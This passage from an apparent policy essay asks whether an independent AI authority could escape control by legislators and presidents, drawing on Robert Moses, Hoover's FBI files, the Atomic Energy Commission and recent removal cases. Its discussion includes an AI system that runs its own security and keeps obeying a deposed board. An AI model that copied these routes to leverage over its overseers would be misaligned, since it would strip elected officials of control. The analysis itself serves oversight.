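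The government can avoid much of this problem by acting early. In early August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finalized a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Whatever the framework's legal merits, a review before release comes when the state has the least to lose by refusing. A legislature could apply the same idea to the AI authority by having another body approve each new system before ministries use it.

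### Whether a short lead could become a lasting one

The measured leads are months long, but they come from a period when people still did much of the research. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argues that once AI systems can do AI research, the leading project could use its own system to pull further ahead.

Suppose two developers improve their systems by one step a month, and the leader is six steps ahead. Any system that reaches a certain level triples the speed of its owner's research. The leader reaches that level first and gains 18 steps over the next six months, while the rival gains six. The rival then reaches that level too, and six months later it is where the leader was when the rival sped up. It is still six months behind, but the gap has grown from six steps to 18. The lead in time grows only if the leader also holds the rival back, for instance by buying up scarce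 chips, or if the rival never gets the same boost.

The table of lags cannot settle the question, because a lag can stay at six months while the difference in ability becomes enormous. That difference matters most to offices that compete with someone. If a six-month lead let an attacker get past every defense, the defenders would depend completely on the board.

The leader would gain less if AI could do only part of the research. If people still had to do a quarter of the work at the old speed, research could go at most four times as fast, however quickly AI systems did the rest.

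Other developers can also automate their research, so the AI authority would have to do so first and then stay ahead. A domestic monopoly would not help it against foreign rivals.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations will likewise have to learn how to use AI, and will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also think governments cannot keep powerful models scarce for long, because the knowledge to build them is widespread and the cost keeps falling.

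The spread of open-weight models in 2026 supports their view on scarcity. The speed of progress is harder to reconcile with their position, since a model that Anthropic would show only to selected partners in April had a public successor in June. The evidence is stronger for their main claim, which is about how quickly organizations change. Even the two companies that found the encryption weaknesses needed months to protect themselves.

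Slow change would help the board because ministries would take years to rely on the AI authority's system, which would give the legislature time to keep a second supplier in business. If the legislature did not use that time, slow change would hurt the board, because the ministries would also need years to leave the system.

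## Earlier agencies that controlled something governments needed or feared

No legislature has yet faced an AI authority, but American politicians have faced civilian agencies whose power did not come only from popularity. Robert Moses's bridge authority in New York had toll money and contracts that legislators could not easily change. J. Edgar Hoover's Federal Bureau of Investigation had secret files on the politicians who oversaw it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held the country's nuclear weapons. Moses and Hoover stayed largely independent for more than thirty years. The AEC had by far the most powerful technology of the three, yet presidents moved nearly all its weapons to the armed forces within about fifteen years, and Congress abolished it in 1974.

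### Robert Moses and the Triborough bonds

New York State set up the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to build a bridge connecting three of New York City's boroughs. The authority borrowed money by selling bonds, repaid investors from the tolls, and was supposed to close once it had paid off the bonds. Robert Moses, who ran it from 1934, kept it open by drafting amendments in 1937 that let it issue new bonds before it had repaid the old ones, as Robert Caro describes in his biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974).

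Moses also wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with the bondholders. Legislators could ordinarily amend the authority's statute, but the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. Once those powers were part of a bond contract, an amendment might break the contract, and the bondholders could sue.

Some of these promises are still law. In *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*, New York State promises bondholders that nobody will build a competing crossing until the authority has repaid them in full. For the main bridges, a competing crossing means any new road connection across the East River north of 73rd Street in Manhattan. The state had given up the simplest way to reduce its dependence on Moses, which was to build its own bridge. Merging authorities did not cancel such promises, because under *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 552-a* a consolidated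 authority takes over the old authorities' property along with all their pledges and covenants.

The tolls also gave Moses money to plan roads and bridges, which mayors wanted but could seldom afford to plan. He could offer a mayor a finished design and part of the cost, provided the city built what he wanted. He could also please banks, unions and insurance firms by giving them business, and he looked after their interests in politics. In a telegram, he asked Governor Averell Harriman to support two Senate bills that would let commercial banks underwrite and trade certain public authority bonds (Moses, 1955).

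Several ordinary checks on the authority failed. Mayors appointed its members but could not easily remove them. Its books were closed to reporters and most officials, and the legislature did not control its budget because tolls paid for everything.

Moses still lost when he needed permission from someone who did not need his money. In 1939 he wanted to build a bridge from Brooklyn to the tip of Manhattan. Civic groups opposed the plan, but the city could not pay for a tunnel on its own and accepted the bridge. The War Department, which had to approve bridges over navigable water, refused, saying that an enemy could bomb the bridge and trap ships in the Brooklyn Navy Yard. Caro attributes the refusal to President Franklin Roosevelt, an old enemy of Moses. The city got its tunnel with federal help.

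### How the state settled with the bondholders

By the 1960s New York's subways and commuter railways were losing money while Triborough had a large surplus. Governor Nelson Rockefeller proposed to merge Triborough into a new regional body, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, and use its tolls to support the trains. The legislature agreed in 1967. Moses could have fought the merger but supported it, because he expected an important position in the new body.

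The bondholders objected, and their trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, sued to protect the contract. Caro thinks the bank would probably have won. Its president, David Rockefeller, was the governor's brother, and the two settled the case in February 1968. The bondholders received another quarter of a percentage point in interest, or $2.50 a year on a $1,000 bond. The merger took effect on March 1, and Moses became a consultant with little to do.

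A later case suggests that the contracts were real obstacles. In 1977 the Supreme Court struck down New York and New Jersey's repeal of a promise that limited how much the Port Authority, another bridge and tunnel body, could spend on passenger trains. Moses lost because New York State's promise about competing crossings was made only for the bondholders' benefit, so nobody could enforce it once they were satisfied. The AI authority could protect itself in a similar way by signing long contracts with lenders or chip suppliers that a new statute would break, but this would work only until the government offered those firms something better.

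Caro's critics doubt that Moses was as powerful as the book claims. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), a collection edited by Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, points out that cities with no equivalent of Moses also cleared slums and built highways through neighborhoods, because federal money paid for it. Joel Schwartz's *The New York Approach* (1993) finds that liberal reformers, universities and hospitals had wanted much of the slum clearance that Caro blames on Moses. If the critics are right, Moses won some of his victories when everyone important wanted the same thing, so they are another example of the observational equivalence problem.

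Moses was also very popular for a long time. He had built beaches and playgrounds, and newspapers presented him as an honest man above politics. That reputation collapsed in the late 1950s, after reporters exposed scandals in his slum clearance program. He gave up most of his city posts in 1960. In 1962 he threatened to resign his state posts, as he had often done to get his way, and Rockefeller accepted. But he kept Triborough, the job that gave him the most money, until 1968. Its tolls and contracts seem to have protected him there for most of a decade after he lost his reputation, but they didn't save his other posts.

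### What Hoover had in his files

Hoover directed the FBI from 1924 until he died in May 1972, under eight presidents. Unlike Moses, he had almost no legal protection, and a president could have dismissed him at any time. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson exempted him from the rule that would have made him retire at 70.

His advantage was information. In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and reported that the Bureau had more than 480,000 files at headquarters on "subversion" investigations alone (Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the*...

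*Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, a chapter of the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), describes how the FBI treated politicians. Its Crime Records Division ran a check on every newly elected governor and member of Congress. Field offices sent in public material and anything else they had. The division kept the results for what it called congressional liaison. Its head said this work included "selling" hostile members on liking the FBI.

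The abuses the committee describes are mostly favors to presidents and attacks on critics, not threats to legislators. In 1961 and 1962 the Bureau tapped the telephones of lobbyists and officials during a fight over sugar quotas, and a Bureau official later wrote that the taps had contributed heavily to the passage of the Kennedy administration's bill. At the 1964 Democratic convention, agents reported Martin Luther King Jr.'s plans to Johnson's staff. In 1967, after seven senators criticized the bombing of North Vietnam, the White House requested and received a summary of the Bureau's information on each of them.

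Hoover also sent presidents political gossip that nobody had asked for. He once told Attorney General Robert Kennedy that a group planned to publish allegations about the president's personal life. Kennedy could have read that as a helpful warning or as a reminder of what Hoover knew. The committee found that Hoover served both parties alike, which strengthened the Bureau whoever was in power.

Hoover could also refuse requests. In 1968 an aide to Vice President Hubert Humphrey asked for a squad like the one at the 1964 convention. Hoover declined and told his agents in Chicago to report only on violence.

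### Fear without threats

Members of Congress widely believed that the Bureau held compromising information on each of them. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could limit a politician's freedom as effectively as surveillance itself. Representative Andrew Young testified that new members learned at orientation that seven agencies kept files on their private lives.

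William Sullivan, a senior FBI official whom Hoover forced out in 1971, later described how the Bureau could use damaging information about a senator. An agent would visit the senator, explain that the Bureau had found the information by chance, and say that it thought he would want to know. According to Sullivan, the agent made no demand, but the senator understood the implied threat. Sullivan had a grudge, so his account may be unreliable, but the method he described would have left little evidence.

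The favors gave Hoover a hold over presidents too, because they had asked for things they would not want the public to know. When Johnson wanted a check on officials connected with the prosecution of his former aide Bobby Baker, an assistant told the Bureau that the president wanted no record of the request. Cartha DeLoach, the Bureau's contact with the White House, recorded it anyway. Richard Nixon's staff had the Bureau tap three reporters and fourteen officials. By the fall of 1971 Nixon wanted Hoover to retire, but Hoover kept his job. The White House taping system recorded Nixon worrying that Hoover might bring the temple down on everyone, including the president.

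In terms of the extended Niskanen model, the cost of refusing, H, had grown with each favor. It fell on the president personally, who might not have managed well without Hoover, though the country would have.

### How much of Hoover's power was reputation

The Bureau worked hard on its image. The Crime Records Division reviewed scripts for radio and television programs, publicized the list of the ten most wanted fugitives, and helped friendly writers. It assisted with a book only if Hoover approved. It refused to deal with some critical reporters and kept a list of hostile people, which had 332 names when the Bureau abolished it. The list included the mystery writer Rex Stout, whose novel *The Doorbell Rang* had portrayed the Bureau unfavorably.

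In its chapter on why control failed, the Church Committee cites both the Bureau's reputation for effectiveness and professionalism and Hoover's ability to win political support and "inspire apprehension" as sources of the Bureau's power.

Historians disagree about how much Hoover's files explain his survival in office. Curt Gentry's *J. Edgar Hoover: The Man and the Secrets* (1991) treats them as central. Beverly Gage's *G-Man* (2022) puts more weight on his popularity and on the support of politicians in both parties, who mostly approved of what they knew he was doing. The archives cannot settle the question. A file that Hoover kept in his own office survives, and *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File*, by Theoharis and Schipper, is a guide to the microfilm edition. But Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed a separate set of his personal files after his death, and these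 might have contained evidence of blackmail if he did blackmail legislators.

The events of 1971 are a partial test. In March burglars stole documents from an FBI office in Pennsylvania, and newspapers published evidence that the Bureau had spied on lawful protesters. Hoover kept his job even though his reputation was falling and President Nixon wanted him gone, which suggests the fear mattered. But Nixon also had an election to win in 1972, and many of his voters still admired Hoover, so Hoover's reputation may still have protected him.

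The files alone were not enough to protect Hoover's successor, L. Patrick Gray, who as acting director controlled the Bureau and most of its records. In 1973 the Senate questioned him about the Bureau's part in the Watergate investigation, and Nixon withdrew his nomination. Hoover had spent decades learning which secrets mattered and building the staff and friendships that made them useful, and Gray had none of that.

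In 1976, Congress limited each FBI director by law to a single ten-year term. The limit stops a director from accumulating influence as Hoover did, but it does not protect directors from dismissal or reduce the Bureau's secrecy. In the years after Hoover's death, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, complained that the attorney general had denied it proper access to the Bureau's investigative files.

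### The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US nuclear program to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five civilian commissioners. The AEC owned all the country's atomic weapons and the material for making them, designed and produced new ones, and by law had no competitor. Few people knew even the size of the stockpile. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes a meeting in April 1947 at which the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Harry Truman the number of bombs, which the written report had left blank. Truman was shocked to learn that there were about 13, none of them assembled.

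The armed forces wanted custody of the atomic weapons, arguing that soldiers could not rely on bombs they had never handled. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer them to the military. Truman refused, saying that custody was a proper function of the civil authorities.

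That was a victory for the AEC, but it kept the bombs only because Truman agreed with Lilienthal. The act let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it, so the AEC had no way to resist if he changed his mind. In April 1951 the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, heard that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for some nuclear components. He called the White House and learned that Truman had already decided to hand them over.

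The AEC's physical control of the weapons was weak too. At one storage site it had 11 people and the military had about 500, who inspected and maintained the weapons under the AEC's supervision. By 1950, two years after Bradbury's objection, nobody doubted that the soldiers could do the work. The AEC tried to keep custody of the largest bombs after the military had moved them to ships, but posting civilians at sea was impractical. From 1956 it made the ships' commanding officers its custodians, although civilian custody was meant to keep the bombs out of the navy's hands.

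In 1961 the AEC sent the White House a paper tracing the decline in its custody of the stockpile. By then presidential orders had left the AEC with less than 10 percent of the weapons. In *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, Belk passed the paper to the national security adviser and called it a "rather poor" way of arguing that the AEC should keep custody.

### A delay in 1961

The AEC did once try to use its control of the weapons. On January 16, 1961, four days before he left office, President Dwight Eisenhower ordered it to transfer more weapons to the military. On February 7 its acting chairman told the new president, John Kennedy, that it would wait to give him time to review the order. The Joint Chiefs protested. In May Kennedy approved the transfers, except for weapons for allied forces, as long as a "substantial reserve" remained at national storage sites. The AEC released one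 batch and held back the rest until the White House explained what the phrase meant. It received clear instructions to proceed after another letter from the Pentagon on June 22.

Possession let the AEC delay for about four and a half months. The delay was possible because the AEC was asking one president to reconsider another's decision, and it ended when Kennedy made his wishes clear. This account comes from the Pentagon's own history, which suggests that the AEC may have used the question to reopen the argument over custody. Even so, it describes the effect on supply as not really critical, because the AEC's factories were far behind schedule and had made fewer weapons than the order called for.

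By 1966 the AEC held about 1,800 finished weapons, roughly 6 percent of the stockpile, at sites the military ran. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, suggested giving them up, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The president agreed in February 1967.

### Why Congress could abolish it

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with the power to act on legislation and hire its own experts. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep the committee fully informed. Few agencies have been overseen so closely. Power Magazine, a trade publication, calls the arrangement a major mistake that blurred the line between Congress and the executive.

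The committee also watched the military, though less successfully. In 1960 some of its members toured Europe and found that American nuclear weapons were already mounted on allied aircraft and missiles, which nobody had told them. They recommended fitting every weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link, a lock that prevents even an officer who has the weapon from firing it without authorization.

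The AEC's end had little to do with weapons. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and in the 1960s critics began to say that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the environment were too weak. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should do the two jobs. Even the AEC's closest allies had decided that nuclear power would do better without it, and the House sponsor of the bill to abolish it was Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) who had led the tour of Europe.

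President Gerald Ford signed a bill on October 11, 1974, that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an energy research administration and a coordinating council (White House, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510*, 1974). The weapons laboratories kept working under the research administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the successor agencies survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

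Congress could abolish the AEC because doing so took away nothing Congress needed. The military already had the finished weapons, and the scientists who designed new ones moved to another agency with their work. The AEC also could not have used the bomb to defend itself, since a threat to set one off over a reorganization bill would not have been credible, and withholding weapons from the armed forces would have looked like treason. Its only remaining defense was its reputation, which had failed. The commissioners may also never have wanted to defy Congress, in which case the AEC's history is weaker evidence of what a determined board could have done.

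### What made the leverage usable

The AEC's monopoly was more exclusive than anything Moses or Hoover had, but the AEC could not use it against the people who controlled the agency. The table compares the features that seem to have mattered.

| | Triborough | FBI | AEC | AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it give or withhold a little at a time? | Yes, project by project | Yes, one report at a time | Barely, by delaying transfers | Yes, ministry by ministry |
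| Could it help or hurt particular politicians? | Yes, with money, jobs and roads | Yes, with secrets | No | Possibly, if it knew what they used the system for |
| Could someone else take over and keep things running? | Yes, once the bondholders agreed | Partly, as Gray found | Yes, soldiers already did the work | Doubtful, unless others had learned how |
| Did overseers know what it had? | Very little | Very little | A great deal | It would depend on the statute |

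The AI authority would clearly have the first feature. Whether it had the second would depend on the records it kept. If ministers and legislators drafted speeches, checked rumors and asked for legal advice through the board's system, the board might have a log of it all. Hoover needed thousands of agents and decades to build his files, but the authority's files would accumulate as people used the service. A limit on members' terms, like the one on FBI directors, would not help much, because the next board would inherit the logs. A legislature could instead keep its own members off the system or require the board to delete its logs.

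The AEC's history is somewhat encouraging on the third. Bradbury was an expert, and he was proved wrong within two years about what soldiers could learn. The board's engineers might be equally wrong if they said that nobody else could run their system. The soldiers learned by doing the daily work, so a legislature that wanted the same result could put another body's engineers in the data centers from the start. Those engineers would have a harder job than the soldiers, though, because a bomb design stayed in service for years, while developers now replace their leading AI models every few months.

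Moses and Hoover were also popular at first, which sustained them while they had little other power. By the time their popularity faded, they controlled things that governments needed or feared. An AI authority might make the same shift much faster if ministries came to depend on it within a few years, and its overseers would have less time to notice.

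## Removal, budgets and statutes

Elected officials can dismiss an agency's leaders, cut its budget or rewrite its statute. These powers work on most ordinary agencies, and replacing the leaders seems to work best. They would fail on the AI authority if its control of a decisive capability deterred officials from interfering, whatever people thought of the agency.

### The record with ordinary agencies

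Weingast and Moran (1982) found that the FTC's choice of cases followed the views of the senators who oversaw it. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), they formalized the argument by adding a legislature to an economic theory in which regulators divide benefits between an industry and its customers to maximize their political support. They again concluded that Congress systematically influenced the FTC's decisions.

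Timothy Muris (1986), who later chaired the FTC, questioned the extent of that influence in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission*, published in the same journal. Weingast and Moran (1986) replied in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice*.

The political scientist Terry Moe made a broader criticism in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987). He argued that the theory neglected presidents and did better at explaining why legislators would want control than how they got it. The FTC's history gives his criticism some support. In 1977, as its Senate subcommittee was becoming more conservative, President Carter appointed Michael Pertschuk as chairman, and the FTC became more aggressive, proposing, for example, strict limits on television advertising to children. For about two years it seems to have followed the president's appointee rather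 than the subcommittee.

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, compared the tools that politicians use to control agencies. They tracked the output of seven federal agencies, including the FTC, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, through the late Carter and early Reagan years. They checked whether output, such as inspections and enforcement cases, changed after political events such as a new agency head, a budget cut, a new law or a critical hearing. All seven agencies responded. Appointments mattered more than budgets, legislation, reorganizations or signals from Congress.

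The period suits the method because President Reagan wanted less regulation and moved quickly, so the changes were large and easy to date. But results from this period may exaggerate how well appointments work in calmer times. An earlier study by Wood found more resistance at the Environmental Protection Agency, where enforcement of clean air law sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the one the White House wanted. Wood concluded that elected officials have less influence over an agency with large resources and a strong will to use them, and the AI authority would probably have both.

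A president can use appointments only when there are vacancies. The members of the AI authority have long fixed terms, so a new government would have to wait years unless it could dismiss them.

### Two rulings on one day

The AI authority belongs to no particular country, but American law is a useful test because it changed so much in 2026. Congress had long protected the members of many commissions by letting presidents dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

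In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglecting their duties. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove at will anyone who uses it. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies.

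On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111-year history. The majority held that courts can review whether a president's cause is good enough, and that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Trump's demand on social media that Cook resign did not count as notice. The president may try again if he follows a proper procedure.

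In the Cook case, the Supreme Court majority refused the government's request on the narrow ground that Cook had received no hearing. The government had expressly chosen not to challenge the Federal Reserve's protection against removal, but Justice Clarence Thomas did so in dissent, and the majority replied that the protection was consistent with the Constitution. Summaries therefore disagree about whether the case settled the constitutional question. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, correctly described a narrow ruling about Cook's chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) is also right to count the case as a holding that the protection is constitutional.

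Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that nobody had briefed the question and that the answer was hard to reconcile with the Slaughter ruling. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The majority answered that the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, had also been free of presidential control.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for settling the matter at once: "I would not risk destabilizing the U. S. economy". He thought even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause turmoil. The Supreme Court based the exception on history, but the Federal Reserve also benefited because some justices thought interference would damage the economy. This comes close to material leverage, but the harm would come from investors losing faith in the central bank. It therefore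 depends on the Federal Reserve's reputation, and the governors could not start or stop it at will.

### Whether the law would protect the AI authority

Under the Slaughter case, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The AI authority's lawyers could point out that the board gives no orders to citizens or companies and only runs a system for ministries. The Supreme Court left some room for this argument by saying that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own work. A body that only tested AI models and reported to Congress might keep its protection from removal.

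The argument would probably fail for a board that served the armed forces. Even the three dissenting justices, who would have kept the protection for the FTC, accepted that courts could stop Congress from obstructing a president's duties in areas such as war and foreign affairs. In June 2025 an appeals court took a broad view of those duties in a case about the US Institute of Peace, which trains mediators, studies conflicts and cannot command anyone. The judges thought the institute probably exercised substantial executive power because it promoted American interests abroad.

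The board also could not easily claim an exception like the Federal Reserve's, because Congress created nothing like the board in the 1790s. Congress could not safely shelter the board inside the Federal Reserve either, because the majority in the Cook case warned in a footnote that it was not approving new regulatory powers that had little to do with monetary policy.

Other countries protect some officials more firmly. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor because EU treaties restrict the grounds for removal. A country could write similar protection for an AI authority into its constitution.

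In the United States, then, fixed terms would limit how long the board's members could serve but would not protect them from being dismissed sooner. If the board remained independent, it would be for reasons other than law. A president might hesitate to dismiss its members because the board was popular, or because dismissing them might interrupt a service the state could not do without.

If the president did not hesitate, the board's leverage would pass to the White House. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the Slaughter ruling, pointed out a similar danger in the powers of regulators. A company that survived an investigation by one agency could face a hostile rule from another, with the president directing both. A president who also controlled the AI authority could decide which parts of the government worked properly. The legislature in the example insulated the board to prevent this,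 so using the dismissal power to curb the board would create the danger the legislature wanted to avoid.

### Carrying out a dismissal

A dismissal letter has no effect until other people act on it. Colleagues have to stop counting the dismissed member's votes, administrators have to stop the salary and cancel the passwords, and guards have to choose whom to let in. If they disagree about who is in charge, police or judges have to decide.

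At the FTC, the chairman, whom Trump had selected, accepted the dismissals. At the Federal Reserve, the court order that protected Cook barred the chairman, Jerome Powell, and the Board of Governors from carrying out her removal, because they would have had to do it. The order did not bind the president. In the Supreme Court, Justice Samuel Alito wondered whether a president could appeal an order that no one bound by it had challenged. Cook was still in office ten months after the letter.

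Staff at the Institute of Peace physically resisted a takeover for a few days. Congress had created the institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation, and it had its own headquarters. On Friday, March 14, 2025, the White House dismissed most of its board, leaving three officials who held seats because of their other posts. Those three replaced the institute's president, George Moose, with Kenneth Jackson, a State Department official. That evening, staff turned away a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, but the team returned on Monday and got in. Washington's police said that the US attorney's office had given them documents naming Jackson as acting president, and that the people Jackson wanted out then left.

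In May, federal judge Beryl Howell declared the takeover unlawful, and the staff went back to work. The appeals court suspended that ruling in June. By then the administration had transferred the building and dismissed most of the employees once.

The institute had a corporate charter, a building, guards and a plausible legal case, and it held out for a weekend. It controlled nothing that the government needed, so the officials outside lost only time by waiting. Neither side had to use force, because the police accepted the paperwork of the executive's representatives.

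Passwords are harder to get past than a front door. In July 2008 Terry Childs, an engineer who had built San Francisco's main computer network, refused to give managers the passwords that controlled it. City services kept running, but nobody else could change the network's settings. Police arrested Childs, and after more than a week in jail he gave the passwords only to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. A jury later convicted him, and he received a four-year sentence.

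San Francisco could wait because the network worked without Childs, and could pressure him because he was one man in a local jail. New members of the AI authority might find the engineers loyal to the old board and the system's passwords changed. The police could let the new members into the data center but could not make an encrypted model run. A judge could jail anyone who withheld the passwords, and most engineers would probably give in. The dispute would be much harder to end if the AI system managed its own security and still followed the old board's instructions, because there would be nobody to arrest.

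The system's capability alone would not protect the board members from dismissal. A president who was sure the staff would stay could quickly dismiss all seven, since replacing them would not in itself stop the system. Dismissal would fail if the system stopped or no longer obeyed the government after the members left. Legislators can prevent that by ensuring that people outside the board can unlock the system and know how to run it.

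### Cutting off the money

Congress has stopped an agency by withholding money. The FTC's funding lapsed during its conflict with Congress over Pertschuk's policies, and the commission had to close for a day on May 1, 1980. Later that month, Congress passed a law restricting several of the commission's projects, including the limits on children's advertising.

Some agencies do not depend on annual grants. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget and pays its bills mainly from interest on the securities it owns. When interest rates rose, its costs exceeded its income by more than $200 billion between 2022 and 2024. It did not have to ask Congress for money, and recorded the shortfall as a sum to recover from future profits.

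The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks and lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a legal cap. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that this arrangement was unconstitutional. A change of leadership could still reduce the bureau's funding, because its director decides how much to request and a 2020 ruling had let presidents dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 Trump replaced the director, and the new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment, saying the $711.6 million it already held was too much. Congress then almost halved the cap in July.

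Financial independence protected the CFPB from a hostile legislature only while the bureau's head wanted the money. A president who could dismiss the AI authority's members could likewise replace them with people who did not want its money, however much it earned from user fees. The fees would help the authority more in a conflict with the legislature if the president supported the authority. Legislators could still cap the fees, as they capped the CFPB's payments, or cut the budgets of the ministries that paid them.

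A budget cut would be dangerous if the ministries could not work without the AI system. A similar problem arises in the United States when Congress fails to pass a budget and the government shuts down. The law lets agencies continue work that protects life and property, so air traffic controllers keep working without pay. In January 2019, on the 35th day of a shutdown, a shortage of controllers delayed flights into New York, and President Trump agreed that day to reopen the government. The controllers had not organized a strike, but the prospect of grounded planes made it too hard to keep refusing to spend. Defunding an AI system that protected the country's networks would put similar pressure on legislators, probably within hours.

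Legislators would have to pay for a substitute before they could credibly threaten a budget cut. The extended Niskanen model gives a rough way to judge what a substitute is worth. In the model, a bureau that wants the largest budget leaves its sponsor with a loss equal to H, the cost of refusing the bureau's terms. If H is 10,000 and a standby supplier costing 3,000 a year would reduce it to 2,000, the sponsor's total loss falls from 10,000 to 5,000, including the cost of the standby. The standby is worth buying even if the sponsor never uses it, as long as it reduces H by more than it costs.

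An auditor might call the standby wasteful duplication, and its budget would be easy to cut after several years in which it wasn't needed. Legislators would also have to make some ministries use it regularly, because otherwise nobody would know whether it worked.

### Changing or repealing the statute

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what Congress can still do about agencies whose members now serve at the president's pleasure:

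- It can take back some or all of an agency's powers, split them among other agencies or abolish the agency.
- The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees.
- Congress can require a minimum number of members, called a quorum, before an agency acts.
- It can require a supermajority of members to approve a decision, which would usually give the minority party a say.

Most of these options need a new law, and a president who controls an agency has a reason to veto any law that weakens it. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Congress can therefore create an AI authority with 51 Senate votes and later need 67 to take back the authority's powers. At the Supreme Court, Justice Gorsuch called this a ratchet. Nearly 300 provisions in federal laws once let one or both chambers cancel an agency's decisions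 without the president's approval, but the Court struck down these legislative vetoes in 1983.

Quorum rules would be a weak check on the AI authority. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum when Trump dismissed one of its members in January 2025, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. The AI authority's system, by contrast, would keep running without a quorum. The board's earlier decisions about which ministries had access would stay in force, and engineers would keep making small daily choices that no member had approved.

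Abolition is the strongest legal power over an agency, but the state may still need the agency's work. Congress could abolish the Atomic Energy Commission because soldiers already had the weapons and the scientists moved to another agency. A law abolishing the AI authority would have to specify who would immediately own its machines and model. If ministries needed two years to change systems, the law would also have to keep the service going until then, and the same staff would probably run it.

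The Second Bank of the United States was a powerful body that fought its own abolition and failed. Private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, and it held the government's deposits and influenced the supply of credit across the country. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend its charter and then won reelection easily. When Jackson moved the government's deposits elsewhere in 1833, the bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut lending sharply, partly to show Congress what the country would lose without the bank. Businesses failed and many petitions reached Washington. But many people blamed Biddle, even some of the bank's allies withdrew their support, and the charter expired in 1836.

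Biddle had real leverage, but using it seemed to confirm Jackson's claim that the bank was too powerful. The bank also had an unusual weakness because its charter had an end date. It needed Congress and the president to agree on a new law, and Jackson vetoed the one Congress passed. If the charter had been permanent, a friendly president could have saved the bank by vetoing a repeal.

The harm that closing the Second Bank could cause did not protect it either. Roberts puts much of the blame for the financial panics of the next seventy-five years on Jackson's campaign, though historians have offered other causes. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913. It had also let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, and chartered a replacement five years later only after severe financial trouble. In both cases, politicians either did not believe the warnings or accepted the risk.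 This is strong evidence against the claim that leverage works regardless of what others believe.

A permanent statute would give an AI authority the advantage that the Second Bank lacked. A legislature could remove that advantage by making the statute expire every five years, say, unless both chambers renewed it. The renewal date would also give ministries a reason to keep their plans for leaving the authority up to date. But the pressure to renew would be greatest at expiry, and legislators might approve whatever the board proposed unless a substitute was ready.

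### Keeping the keys in other hands

In all these cases, the legal power worked when someone outside the agency could continue its work or the work could stop without much harm.

| Check | What could defeat it | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Only people loyal to the old board can unlock or run the system | Keys held elsewhere, and outside engineers who already work on the system |
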